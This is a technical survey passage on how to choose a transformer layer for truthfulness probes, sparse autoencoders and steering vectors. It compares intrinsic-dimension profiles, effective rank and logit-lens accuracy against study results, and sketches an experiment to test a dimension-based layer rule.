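An earlier rule takes the layer just after the peak. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated a separate dimension for each answer from the distances $Q_1, \ldots, Q_T$ between its activation and its $T$ nearest neighbours:

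$$m = \left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ln\frac{Q_T}{Q_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

With $T = 2$, this reduces to $1/\ln\mu$, the TwoNN estimate from a single point. They summed $m$ over all answers at each layer and used the layer after the one with the highest total, because in their plots performance rose and fell one or two layers after the dimension did.

They used the dimension of these activations directly as the score, without training a probe, on the hypothesis that true answers resemble natural text more closely and so have a lower dimension. With a correction for uneven density, the average AUROC over four question datasets was 0.746 for Llama-2-7B and 0.764 for Llama-2-13B. The best alternative, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It scored 0.694 and 0.736.

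When Wang, Cao and colleagues tried the method on newer models, it averaged only 0.530 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 for Mistral, little better than guessing. Reading the end of the first sentence raised these figures only to 0.584 and 0.563. Using dimension as the score probably caused most of this failure, since trained probes did much better on the same answers. But the layer rule seems to have failed too, because the score did much worse at the chosen layer than at its best layer.

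The shape of the profile may explain why the layer rule failed. Yin and colleagues describe a single hump, in which the dimension rises over the first few layers and then gradually falls, so the global maximum is also the first peak. When a model has a higher late peak, the same rule selects a layer near the output. In the invented 16-layer profile above, it would select the last layer.

Differences in labelling may explain part of the drop in scores. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, was at least 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores about 0.29 on the usual version of ROUGE-L, so it counts as false. A score that picks out wordy answers could therefore do well against these labels without detecting falsehoods. The estimate was also not very local, because it used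 500 neighbours, a quarter of the 2,000 answers from each dataset.

### A broader test on encoder models

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested many label-free rules on a wider range of tasks, and choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension did badly. The main results cover 12 encoder models, such as BERT, which read text in both directions. Most of them learned by filling in missing words. The tasks included sorting texts by sentiment or topic, deciding how two sentences relate, and rating how similar they are. The researchers trained linear probes and small neural networks at every layer with three random seeds, covering 383 combinations of model, dataset and set-up.

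| Rule | Gain over the last layer (points) | Regret (points) | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.517 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.428 |
| Last layer | 0 | 3.00 | 0.389 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 3.89 | 0.347 |
| Oracle layer | 3.00 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing the layer with the highest TwoNN estimate was 0.90 points worse than always using the last layer. It was also less likely to find one of the three best layers. Effective rank did somewhat better than the last layer, and the best rule was the Stable Geometry Index, which Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues designed themselves. It gives each layer a score

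$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

and selects the highest. $R$ is large when the singular values depart from a power law, and $C$ grows with effective rank. $S$ combines three quantities: two measures of how evenly sized the largest and smallest singular values are, and the TwoNN dimension. $P$ favours certain depths regardless of the activations. It is proportional to $x^4(1-x)$, where $x$ is relative depth, so it is highest at 0.8.

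Intrinsic dimension might still be useful as part of such an index, but the published ablation doesn't test it separately. Removing $S$, which includes two singular-value measures as well as the dimension, reduced the gain over the last layer from 1.20 to 0.94 points. The dimension could account for all of that loss or none of it, and could even be slightly harmful. Removing the depth term instead reduced the gain to 0.73, and removing $C$ instead reduced it to zero, so effective rank contributes more to the gain than intrinsic dimension could.

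The main comparison also doesn't include a fixed middle layer or a fixed relative depth of 0.8 as baselines. The second would be especially useful because the depth term contributes so much to the index.

The results for decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama and Mistral, are weak. In 48 combinations, the index gained only 0.11 points over the last layer, out of a possible 1.60. The combinations covered four small models, the largest with about 500 million parameters, and only multiple-choice tasks. In half of them, the probe read the "CLS" position, which is the first token in BERT. If it was also the first token here, it couldn't contain any information about the question, because tokens in a left-to-right model have no access to later ones. In a small additional test on Qwen3.5-4B, the index gained 0.89 points across six comparisons, but the chosen layers still fell 2.90 points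 short of the best ones. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues don't give separate decoder-only figures for choosing by intrinsic dimension.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The poor result for intrinsic dimension on encoders doesn't contradict the good result on hallucinations, because the studies tested different rules. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues used the global maximum, which also did poorly in the hallucination experiment. They didn't test the first effective peak, and using it could lead to quite different layers if many of their encoders have a high late peak or a small early bump that happens to be the maximum.

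The models and tasks also differ. An encoder doesn't have to use its last layers to predict the next token, and in this study the last layer was a fairly strong choice, with even the oracle layer improving on it by only 3 points. Detecting a false answer may depend on different information from detecting sentiment or similarity.

The best layer can also depend on how token activations are combined. Across the 25 models that Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues studied, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of cases when activations were averaged over tokens, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they were read from the CLS position. A useful rule for choosing a layer has to account for this, so a profile measured on last tokens may be a poor guide for a probe that reads averaged activations.

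Sampling error may also have made intrinsic dimension perform worse in this study. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues computed each layer's geometry from 10% of the data. MRPC has 3,668 training sentence pairs, which leaves about 367 points. With that many points, the standard error of a TwoNN estimate is at least 5%, enough to change which of several layers with similar dimensions has the highest estimate. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole result, because other datasets in the study provided thousands of points.

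### When almost any layer will do

For some probes, no rule for choosing a layer can improve results much. In their ten-depth sweep of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker tested three concepts: whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether a question is "unknown", meaning that none of the model's six attempts was correct.

Early layers were clearly worse. At one-eighth of the depth, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.89 for truth and between 0.65 and 0.78 for "unknown". But from three-eighths of the depth upwards, AUROC varied by no more than 0.03 for any combination of model and concept. For truth in Llama, for example, it was 0.958 at three-eighths, 0.959 at the middle and 0.937 at seven-eighths.

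Unlike the hallucination experiment, these results include a fixed middle layer. In all nine combinations, the layer at half depth was within 0.003 of the best depth tested, and the average gap was about 0.001. The sweep skipped some layers, so it may have missed a slightly better one, but the smooth curves make a large improvement unlikely.

These results differ from the hallucination results even though both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect something close to truth. A likely reason is that they probed different kinds of text. Sadeghi and Becker probed either the end of a short answer from a dataset or the end of the prompt, before the model generated an answer. Neither contains the repetition and drift often found in the model's own longer answers. They also calculated their probes with a formula, which avoids the random variation of training a neural network.

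They also found that the choice of token position could matter more than the choice of layer. Scoring every token with the same probe and keeping the highest score lowered AUROC for truth by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with scoring only the last token. Moving the probe between any two layers past three-eighths of the model's depth would have lowered it by less.

Neither this study nor the hallucination experiment included OPT, whose late first peak would make it a better test of the rule.

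### Evidence from video and music models

Results from video models suggest that high intrinsic dimension isn't a general sign of a good layer. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that process video, often together with text or sound. Across 21 comparisons on recognising and grouping actions in videos, the layer with the highest local dimension had an average regret of 9.97 points (lower is better), compared with 4.47 for the layer with the lowest local dimension, 2.49 for the last layer and 1.43 for the layer with the highest effective rank.

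Within a single model, LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B, the rank correlation between dimension and performance was 0.94 for recognising actions in one dataset and −0.38 in another. Taking the first peak instead of the maximum wouldn't solve this problem. In two of the other models, performance on one dataset kept improving after the dimension passed its maximum, so a rule based on that peak would have chosen a layer too early.

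The evidence from music models is more encouraging. In *What Makes a Good Layer?*, Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured TwoNN dimension on 10,000 clips in 12 models and compared the profiles with probe performance on 15 tasks. For tasks that didn't concern pitch or harmony, such as recognising genre or tracking beats, the average rank correlation between dimension and probe performance was 0.76, the highest of any measure they tried. In models that predict the next piece of audio, as language models predict the next token, the dimension had a single sharp peak near the best layers for genre and rhythm. But intrinsic dimension failed for recognising keys and chords, where only a measure designed for changes of pitch worked consistently.

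In this study, a fixed middle layer was on average 2.1 points worse than the oracle layer, while the layer ranked highest by a geometric measure was 1.0 point worse. Most of the advantage came from models that predict the next piece of audio, where the middle layer was 3.4 points worse than the oracle and the geometrically chosen layer was 0.9 points worse. But for each group of tasks, Kanatas and colleagues used whichever measure had best matched performance in the same results, and this wasn't always intrinsic dimension. That biases the comparison towards the geometric method, and someone facing a new task wouldn't know in advance which measure to use.

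Taking the best of the three highest-ranked layers reduced the gap to 0.4 points but required training three probes. The equivalent for language models would be to test the first peak and a few layers around it on held-out data. This would protect against small errors in the profile, but testing a few layers around the middle layer would offer similar protection without needing a profile.

### Choosing with very few labels

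The profile may be most useful when labels are scarce. With only 50 validation answers, half of them false, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.07, so a sweep could easily choose a poor layer. A profile can use thousands of unlabelled answers, which makes it much less noisy.

There is little evidence yet on whether this works in practice. In the music study, the geometric rule's advantage over the middle layer was about the same for tasks with fewer than 1,000 training clips (1.1 points) as for those with at least 6,000 (1.0 point). Wang, Cao and colleagues had 10,000 labelled answers for training and validation on every question dataset, so their experiment doesn't show how well the profile works with few labels. Repeating it with 50 or 100 labels, and with a fixed middle layer for comparison, would test the profile where it could be most useful.

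## Choosing a layer for a sparse autoencoder

SAE developers choose layers mostly by convention or from small comparisons. No published study seems to have trained SAEs at layers picked from a dimension profile and compared them with SAEs at other layers. The case for using a profile to choose layers therefore depends on whether high intrinsic dimension should lead to better features, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

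### Where developers put them

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same design, using a layer five-sixths of the way through each. For GPT-2 small, they used layer 8 of 12. They wanted a layer near the end that "should contain many features" but was not yet specialised in predicting the next token. In early trials, SAEs on the last layer of GPT-2 small were qualitatively worse than those on layer 8.

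Researchers working with Llama 3.1 8B often use layer 19 of 32. Suresh and colleagues used a ready-made SAE for that layer, which the company Goodfire had trained on a million chat conversations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also reports training all its SAEs on layer 19. *Less is Enough* (2026) compares layers 8, 16 and 24 of the instruction-tuned version and chooses layer 16. Layer 8 had a higher reconstruction error, and layer 24 did worse on downstream tasks, including toxic text detection, where the gap was 3.46%.

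Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but the largest dictionaries, with about a million features, exist at only three layers of each model. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of Google's model card, lists these as layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26 for the smaller model and 9, 20 and 31 of 42 for the larger. Gemma Scope numbers layers from zero, so these layers are about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model.

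The successor, Gemma Scope 2, has SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* also lists a set at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of depth, in several dictionary sizes. For finding features connected to a model's behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs trained on a subset of layers.

Other suites also cover every layer. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, a third-party summary, describes SAEs for each layer of seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active features per token. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* announces SAEs for all layers of three Gemma models. Its authors trained these SAEs because they had computing time left over.

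Researchers also choose some layers because benchmarks use them. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows the SAEBench benchmark in using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses layer 12 of the same Gemma model. Using a shared layer makes training methods easier to compare, but findings about SAEs in general may partly reflect the choice of layer.

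None of these reasons involves intrinsic dimension. The full suites also reduce the need for a selection rule, because anyone studying Gemma 2 2B can try the SAEs at all 26 layers without training any. A rule would mainly help people who have to train their own.

### Intrinsic dimension doesn't count features

A layer with high intrinsic dimension may be a good choice because activations that vary in more independent ways might contain more features. In the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, abstract information also became readable at the first peak in intrinsic dimension, so an autoencoder trained there might learn more features about meaning.

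However, the number of features and the intrinsic dimension can be almost unrelated. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, using at most $k$ features from a dictionary of $m$. Activations that use the same set of features differ only in their coefficients, so they lie on a flat surface of at most $k$ dimensions. Another set of features gives another surface, so the activations as a whole lie on many surfaces, each with at most $k$ dimensions however large $m$ is.

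A dictionary of $m = 16{,}384$ features with $k = 50$ active at a time has about $10^{146}$ possible sets of active features, but the intrinsic dimension near a typical point is still at most 50. A dictionary four times as large has about $10^{176}$ possible sets and the same limit. The limit is also 50 for a dictionary of only 50 features that are always active. An intrinsic dimension of 50 is therefore compatible with 50 features or a million.

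The dimension can also be lower than $k$, since coefficients often don't vary independently. If one feature is always twice as strong as another, the two together add only one dimension.

In real models, the intrinsic dimension, the number of linear directions and the number of SAE features can differ widely. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) found that most well-formed texts had an intrinsic dimension between 5 and 15, measured over the tokens of each text at the last layer. They estimated the number of linear directions at around 60, and used SAEs with about 16,000 features to interpret the results.

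The number of features found also depends on the dictionary size. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They found that 15,973 features were active often enough to count when 16,384 were available, and 249,566 when 1,048,576 were available. The layer's intrinsic dimension was the same for both because the activations were the same.

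If intrinsic dimension is informative about an SAE, it is more likely to be about $k$, the number of active features. $k$ coefficients can't capture variation in more than $k$ independent directions while the same features stay active. At equal $k$, a layer where intrinsic dimension peaks might therefore be harder to reconstruct, which would make it a worse choice by the most common measure. But most published estimates of intrinsic dimension are below 38, and many SAEs use 32 to 100 active features, so this limit may rarely matter.

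### Why the limit may not hold in a measured profile

The limit of $k$ applies to very small neighbourhoods, and real samples are too sparse to provide them. Suppose 10,000 activations each use 50 features chosen at random from 16,384, and the features have perpendicular directions and nearly equal strengths. Two activations share 0.15 features on average, and even the nearest neighbour of a typical activation usually shares only three of its 50.

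When feature strengths are about 1, the squared distance between two activations is about twice the number of features that one has and the other lacks. It is about 94 for the nearest neighbour and 100 for a pair that shares no features, so the distances are about 9.7 and 10. Because these distances are so similar, TwoNN estimates a dimension far above 50, even though each surface has only 50 dimensions.

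Real estimates are much lower, so features in real models can't combine this randomly. Texts on the same subject presumably share many features, whose strengths may rise and fall together. A peak in the profile could mean that more features are active, that their strengths vary more independently, or that neighbouring texts share fewer of them. It could also be noise. The profile can't distinguish between these causes, which have different implications for an SAE.

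SAEs work poorly on high-dimensional data that lacks sparse structure. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 components, which vary in 768 independent directions and contain no features. As they enlarged the dictionary, the error fell as a power of dictionary size with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar width. If we ignore the irreducible error, a dictionary ten times larger would cut the error by about 9% for the random vectors and 45% for the activations. Choosing by high dimension alone would favour the random vectors.

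Another problem is that profiles and SAEs usually use different tokens. Cheng and colleagues measured only the last token of each text, while an SAE usually trains on nearly all tokens. Position matters because Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct. Researchers should therefore measure the profile on random tokens from the SAE's training text, excluding the first token for reasons explained below.

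### How quality changes with depth

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs throughout GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features of which 32 were active, and their measures favoured different layers:

| Measure | Change with depth in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, scaled by the variance | Lowest in early layers, then rises until an improvement in the last two |
| Harm to next-token prediction when the SAE's output replaces the activation | Gets steadily worse |
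| How well short patterns of tokens explain a feature | Best in early layers |
| How well a single feature detects a known property | Better in later layers |
| How few output tokens each feature affects | Better in later layers |

Reconstruction alone would favour an early layer, but early features tend to follow particular words, which is why token patterns explain them so well. Layer 8 is a compromise between these measures, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different layer. Reconstruction error kept rising until near the end of the model, so the results give little sign that reconstruction gets harder at a mid-layer peak in dimension and then easier again. This is only weak evidence against a link between reconstruction error and dimension, because Cheng and colleagues didn't profile GPT-2 small.

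*Less is Enough* reports the opposite trend in early layers, with layer 8 of Llama harder to reconstruct than layers 16 and 24. Training time might explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs at earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, so training on the same number of tokens at every layer can leave the early SAEs undertrained. The models also differ greatly in size, and three layers are too few to show the shape of a curve.

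The choice of layer may hardly matter for some uses. Suresh and colleagues detect inputs unlike the training data by combining reconstruction error with the activity of unusual features. Their classifications stayed consistent whichever layer they used.

The choice of layer could matter a lot to someone interested in one property. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) used an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, to look for features related to contradiction and paradox. A linear probe for whether a statement was coherent had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at that layer and 0.79 at layer 18. With only 85 statements, it is uncertain exactly which layer is best, but this kind of probe could still help a researcher decide which SAEs to examine.

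### Which scores are comparable between layers

Activations generally grow longer with depth, and some measures change for that reason alone. If activations are three times as long at one layer as at another, the same relative error gives a mean squared error nine times as large. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoid this by dividing the squared error by the variance, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. *AudioSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs at every layer of audio models, scales each activation to length one so that scores are comparable across layers.

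Dividing by the variance solves only part of the problem. In Lee's data, a single direction accounted for 92.2% of the variance at layer 12, and an activation's position along it was almost perfectly correlated with the activation's length (0.99995). An SAE that reproduced only this direction would explain 92% of the variance. When Lee scaled every activation to the same length, the direction's share fell to 26.1%. The two highest-variance directions accounted for 94.3% of the unscaled variance at layer 12 and 74.4% at layer 18, so it is easier for an SAE to explain a large share of the variance at layer 12.

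First tokens cause a related problem. At most layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the activation vector at the first position was more than ten times as long as those at other positions. SAEs reconstructed it with a low relative error, but replacing it with the reconstruction still harmed predictions badly, probably because later tokens depend on it through attention. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies such problems. The simplest precaution is to leave out the first token, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* does.

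The share of loss recovered looks comparable but hides most of the differences. With $H$ for the model's next-token loss, it is

$$\frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{original}}},$$

where $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. For one SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with zeros. The score is 9.39 / 9.50, or 0.99. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.50 instead of 0.11 would still score 0.95.

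Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Reporting the increase in loss directly is better, although the increase depends on the layer as well as the dictionary. An error at an early layer passes through more of the network, which may correct some of it or make it worse.

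Interpretability scores also need controls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the problem in its title. A metric that can't separate a trained model from a random one is unlikely to rank the layers of a trained model reliably. Explanations based on token patterns also favour features tied to particular words, so they would count against a layer with more abstract features.

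Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. The SAE type with the best reconstruction matched the true features poorly, while the type that matched them best reconstructed the data poorly. The comparison is between training methods at one site rather than between layers, but it is a good reason not to choose a layer by reconstruction alone.

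| Measure | Comparable between layers? |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | No, it grows with the square of activation length |
| Fraction of variance unexplained | Mostly, after scaling vectors to equal length and leaving out first tokens |
| Active features per token | Yes, but best held equal by design |
| Dead features (those that almost never activate) | Yes, with the same definition and the same training |
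| Increase in next-token loss | Mostly, though the rest of the network differs |
| Share of loss recovered | Poorly, because nearly every SAE scores close to 1 |
| Detecting known properties with a few features | Yes, alongside a probe on the unprocessed activations |
| Automated interpretability scores | Only with a random model as a control |

Counts of influential features have a similar weakness if they use the same threshold at every layer. Sarkar and Deka scored each feature of Gemma 2 2B by how much it affected the output. The minimum score for the top 2% of a layer's features fell twenty-fold between layers 1 and 23. A fixed threshold would therefore find many influential features in early layers and few in late ones.

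Matching the number of active features across layers takes some care with ready-made dictionaries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the standard Gemma Scope SAEs as having about 100 active features on average. The transcoders selected in that paper, which imitate an MLP instead of reconstructing their own input, have between 70 and 115 over the first ten layers. More active features make reconstruction easier, so differences of this size could easily change how the layers rank on reconstruction.

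### Training on several layers at once

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to train a single SAE on the activations from every layer. Lawson and colleagues did this, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, since the residual stream carries information forwards.

For a single token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could change from token to token. The variance of a feature's active layer was about a hundred times greater across many tokens than for a single token. A feature may therefore have no single best layer, and an SAE at one layer might detect it in only some texts.

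Training the shared dictionary takes about as much compute as training separate SAEs for all the layers. Its quality varied between models. With 32 active features, it left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in five Pythia models and raised their loss by 0.40 to 0.57. In Gemma 2 2B, it left 21% unexplained and raised the loss by 1.48. In Llama 3.2 3B, it left 30% unexplained but raised the loss by only 0.35.

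The increase for Gemma is much larger than the 0.11 for the single-layer SAE above. This comparison is biased against the shared dictionary, because Gemma Scope SAEs generally use about three times as many active features and the 0.11 comes from only one layer. Lawson and colleagues describe their SAEs as comparable to single-layer ones overall.

Others share a dictionary more selectively. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues) adds a router that weights activations from several layers before a shared SAE processes them. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains SAEs for groups of layers to save compute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies a related idea to transcoders, letting the number of active features differ between layers. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) keeps one SAE per layer but increases dictionary size with depth, from three to five times the activation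 width, on the view that later layers contain more features. The calculation above gives no reason to expect that setting dictionary size by intrinsic dimension would work.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep separate SAEs but try to stop them from learning the same things. They choose a few layers and fit a linear prediction of each chosen layer from the one before it. The later SAE then trains only on what the prediction misses,

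$$r_{\text{later}} = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c).$$

The SAE's output is added back to the prediction to recover the full activation. The experiments on Pythia-1.4B used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, dictionaries of 65,536 features and between 40 and 320 active features.

The residualized SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78–86%, against 82–90%), but they preserved the model's predictions better when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers using clean activations. With 320 active features, the loss was 2.398, against 2.260 for the untouched model. When the SAEs had 40 active features, five features from the residualized SAEs also detected known properties more accurately than five from ordinary ones (0.879 against 0.849), but this advantage nearly disappeared at 320.

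The results were less favourable to residualized SAEs in a more realistic test, in which each SAE received activations already altered by the SAEs before it. Ordinary SAEs did better when very few features were active, and residualized ones did better when 160 or 320 were active.

This method still requires someone to choose the layers, and Poduval and colleagues spaced them evenly. A dimension profile of the residual stream would be a poor guide, because the later SAEs train on the part of the activations that an earlier layer doesn't predict. If dimension matters to the choice at all, the relevant profile would be that of this leftover part, which depends on which earlier layer makes the prediction.

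### The experiment that would test the rule

The closest existing work is by Sarkar and Deka, who report a measure of dimension alongside SAEs at eight depths. They use effective rank to estimate how many directions in a layer affect the model's output, which is different from intrinsic dimension. They describe this number as constant across depth, but they counted the top 2% of features at every layer, which always gives 328 out of 16,384. They estimated the full quantity only at layer 12, at about 1,990 with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. The upper end is more than twice the largest possible value, 2,304. Their results don't show whether intrinsic dimension predicts SAE quality.

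A researcher could run a rough pilot without training anything. They would measure the intrinsic-dimension profile of Gemma 2 2B and compare it with the scores of the Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers, choosing versions with similar numbers of active features. This would show how much SAE quality varies with depth. If the scores barely changed between a third and three-quarters of the way through the model, no rule for choosing a layer could help much, and the larger experiment would be hard to justify.

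The larger experiment needs at least two models, such as Pythia-6.9B, which has a typical profile, and OPT-6.7B, which has a late first peak. The researcher should measure both profiles on tokens from the SAE training text and fix the rule and its window before training any SAEs. The last-token profile is also worth measuring, since it might lead to a different choice of layer.

Training at every second layer of each model would be enough to find the best region, with extra SAEs wherever a rule picks a layer in between. The comparison should then include these choices:

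- the first effective peak, the end of that peak and the valley
- the exact middle, and the three-quarters and five-sixths depths that Gao and colleagues used
- the relative depth that works best in the other model
- the layer where ordinary probes on the unprocessed activations do best.

The probe baseline is especially important because, if the best layer for ordinary probes is also the best for SAE features, a probe sweep lasting seconds would be enough to choose the layer.

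Each SAE should have the same architecture, dictionary size, training text and number of tokens. For example, each could have 16,384 features and train on 500 million tokens, with 32, 64 and 128 active features in separate runs. The input vectors should have equal length. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate varied between layers by up to a factor of two, so every layer should get the same small learning-rate search. Training a few SAEs for twice as long would show whether those on early layers had not converged.

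Comparing layers requires several random seeds, because two runs can learn different features. In the additional layer tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of features that two runs had in common ranged from about 6% to over 70% across settings. If the accuracy of feature-based detection had a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, three seeds per layer would give a standard error of about 0.008 for the difference between two layers, so only gaps above about 0.016 (two standard errors) would be convincing.

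The main outcome should be how accurately a few features detect a fixed list of properties, reported separately for surface and abstract properties. A second outcome should be whether changing those features alters the model's behaviour as expected. Reconstruction error, the increase in loss, dead features and agreement between seeds would help explain the results. The researcher could include deliberately damaged SAEs as controls, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does by randomising the weights or shuffling the learned directions. The researcher should drop any measure on which the damaged SAEs score nearly as well as real ones.

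Success in Pythia alone would be weak evidence for the rule, because Pythia's peak includes the middle layer. The strongest evidence against the rule would be if the best SAE layer were at the same relative depth in OPT as in Pythia, even though the peak is at a different depth. The rule would also fail if, after accounting for seed variation, the peak layer's regret in OPT were no smaller than that of the middle layer or the best probe layer. It would also count against the rule if the peak layer were harder to reconstruct with the same number of active features but no better for detecting abstract properties.

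## Choosing a layer for a steering vector

Researchers have proposed several methods for choosing a steering layer without testing every layer. Most of these methods use labelled examples of the target concept. At each layer, they measure how close the concept is to the model's output, how well positive and negative examples separate, or how much the examples agree. An intrinsic-dimension profile uses no labels, so a profile measured on general text gives the same layer for every concept. None of the methods below chooses layers by intrinsic dimension, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether doing so works.

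### From a difference of averages to a different output

Mean-difference steering starts from $N$ pairs of inputs, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, where only the first of each pair shows the concept. Writing $h_\ell(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$, the steering vector is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\big).$$

The researcher adds $\alpha\, v_\ell$ to the activations, where $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, this moves the mean activation of the negative examples to the original mean of the positive examples.

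Whether adding $\alpha v_\ell$ to the activations at layer $\ell$ changes the model's output depends on the later layers. For a small edit, an output score $s$ changes by about $\alpha\,\nabla s \cdot v_\ell$, where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of $s$ with respect to the activations at layer $\ell$. A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on this gradient.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, positive examples are at (1, 0.1) and negative ones at (−1, −0.1), and the later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe can detect the concept perfectly from the first coordinate. The steering vector is the difference between the two points, (2, 0.2), but only the 0.2 affects the output. Raising $\alpha$ tenfold would compensate, but it would also push the first coordinate far outside its normal range.

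Billa found that in Gemma-2-2B, the layer where a probe is most accurate can be almost useless or almost ideal for steering, depending on the concept. On prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at that layer raised the target token's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. On arithmetic prompts, the increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

### Reading the answer with the logit lens

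Billa's own predictor uses the logit lens, which is the name for applying the model's output step (its final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$) to an intermediate activation. For $N$ prompts with correct next tokens $t_i$, the linear accuracy at layer $\ell$ is

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_u \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_u = t_i\Big],$$

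which is the share of prompts where the correct token already ranks first. Together with two supporting measures, it makes up what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. It needs no training, and one ordinary pass per prompt supplies the activations for every layer. Billa estimates that this takes about a thirtieth of the computation of a steering sweep on a 32-layer model.

It might predict steering because the output step is roughly linear. Applying this step to $h_\ell + v_\ell$ gives about the same result as applying it to $h_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ separately and adding the results. A vector that points towards "Paris" in the output space should therefore raise the probability of "Paris". This argument ignores what any remaining layers would do to the vector, so it is strongest near the end of the model.

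Billa tested the idea on five families of prompts: sequences, word transformations (such as plurals and opposites), analogies, arithmetic and geography. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, linear accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The table shows how much steering increased the target token's probability at layers chosen in different ways.

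| Prompts | Best layer | Highest linear accuracy | Always the second-last layer | Best probe layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformations | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | Not reported |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | Not reported |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer by linear accuracy gave the best layer or one almost as good every time. Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect, with an increase of at most 0.006 in any family. But steering at the second-last layer, which requires no measurement, lost only 0.006 on average. Most of the advantage over the middle layer therefore comes from steering late, and measuring linear accuracy made a noticeable difference only for geography and arithmetic. The rule also had to exclude the final layer. When Billa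 included it, the rule selected that layer for geography, and steering there achieved 0.1% of the best possible effect.

Billa pooled these five families in this one model to get a partial correlation of 0.507, holding layer index constant. For individual families, it ranged from 0.37 for geography to 0.87 for sequences. Holding layer index constant removes only a straight-line trend, so two quantities that both stayed flat and then climbed because of depth alone could still have a partial correlation close to 1.

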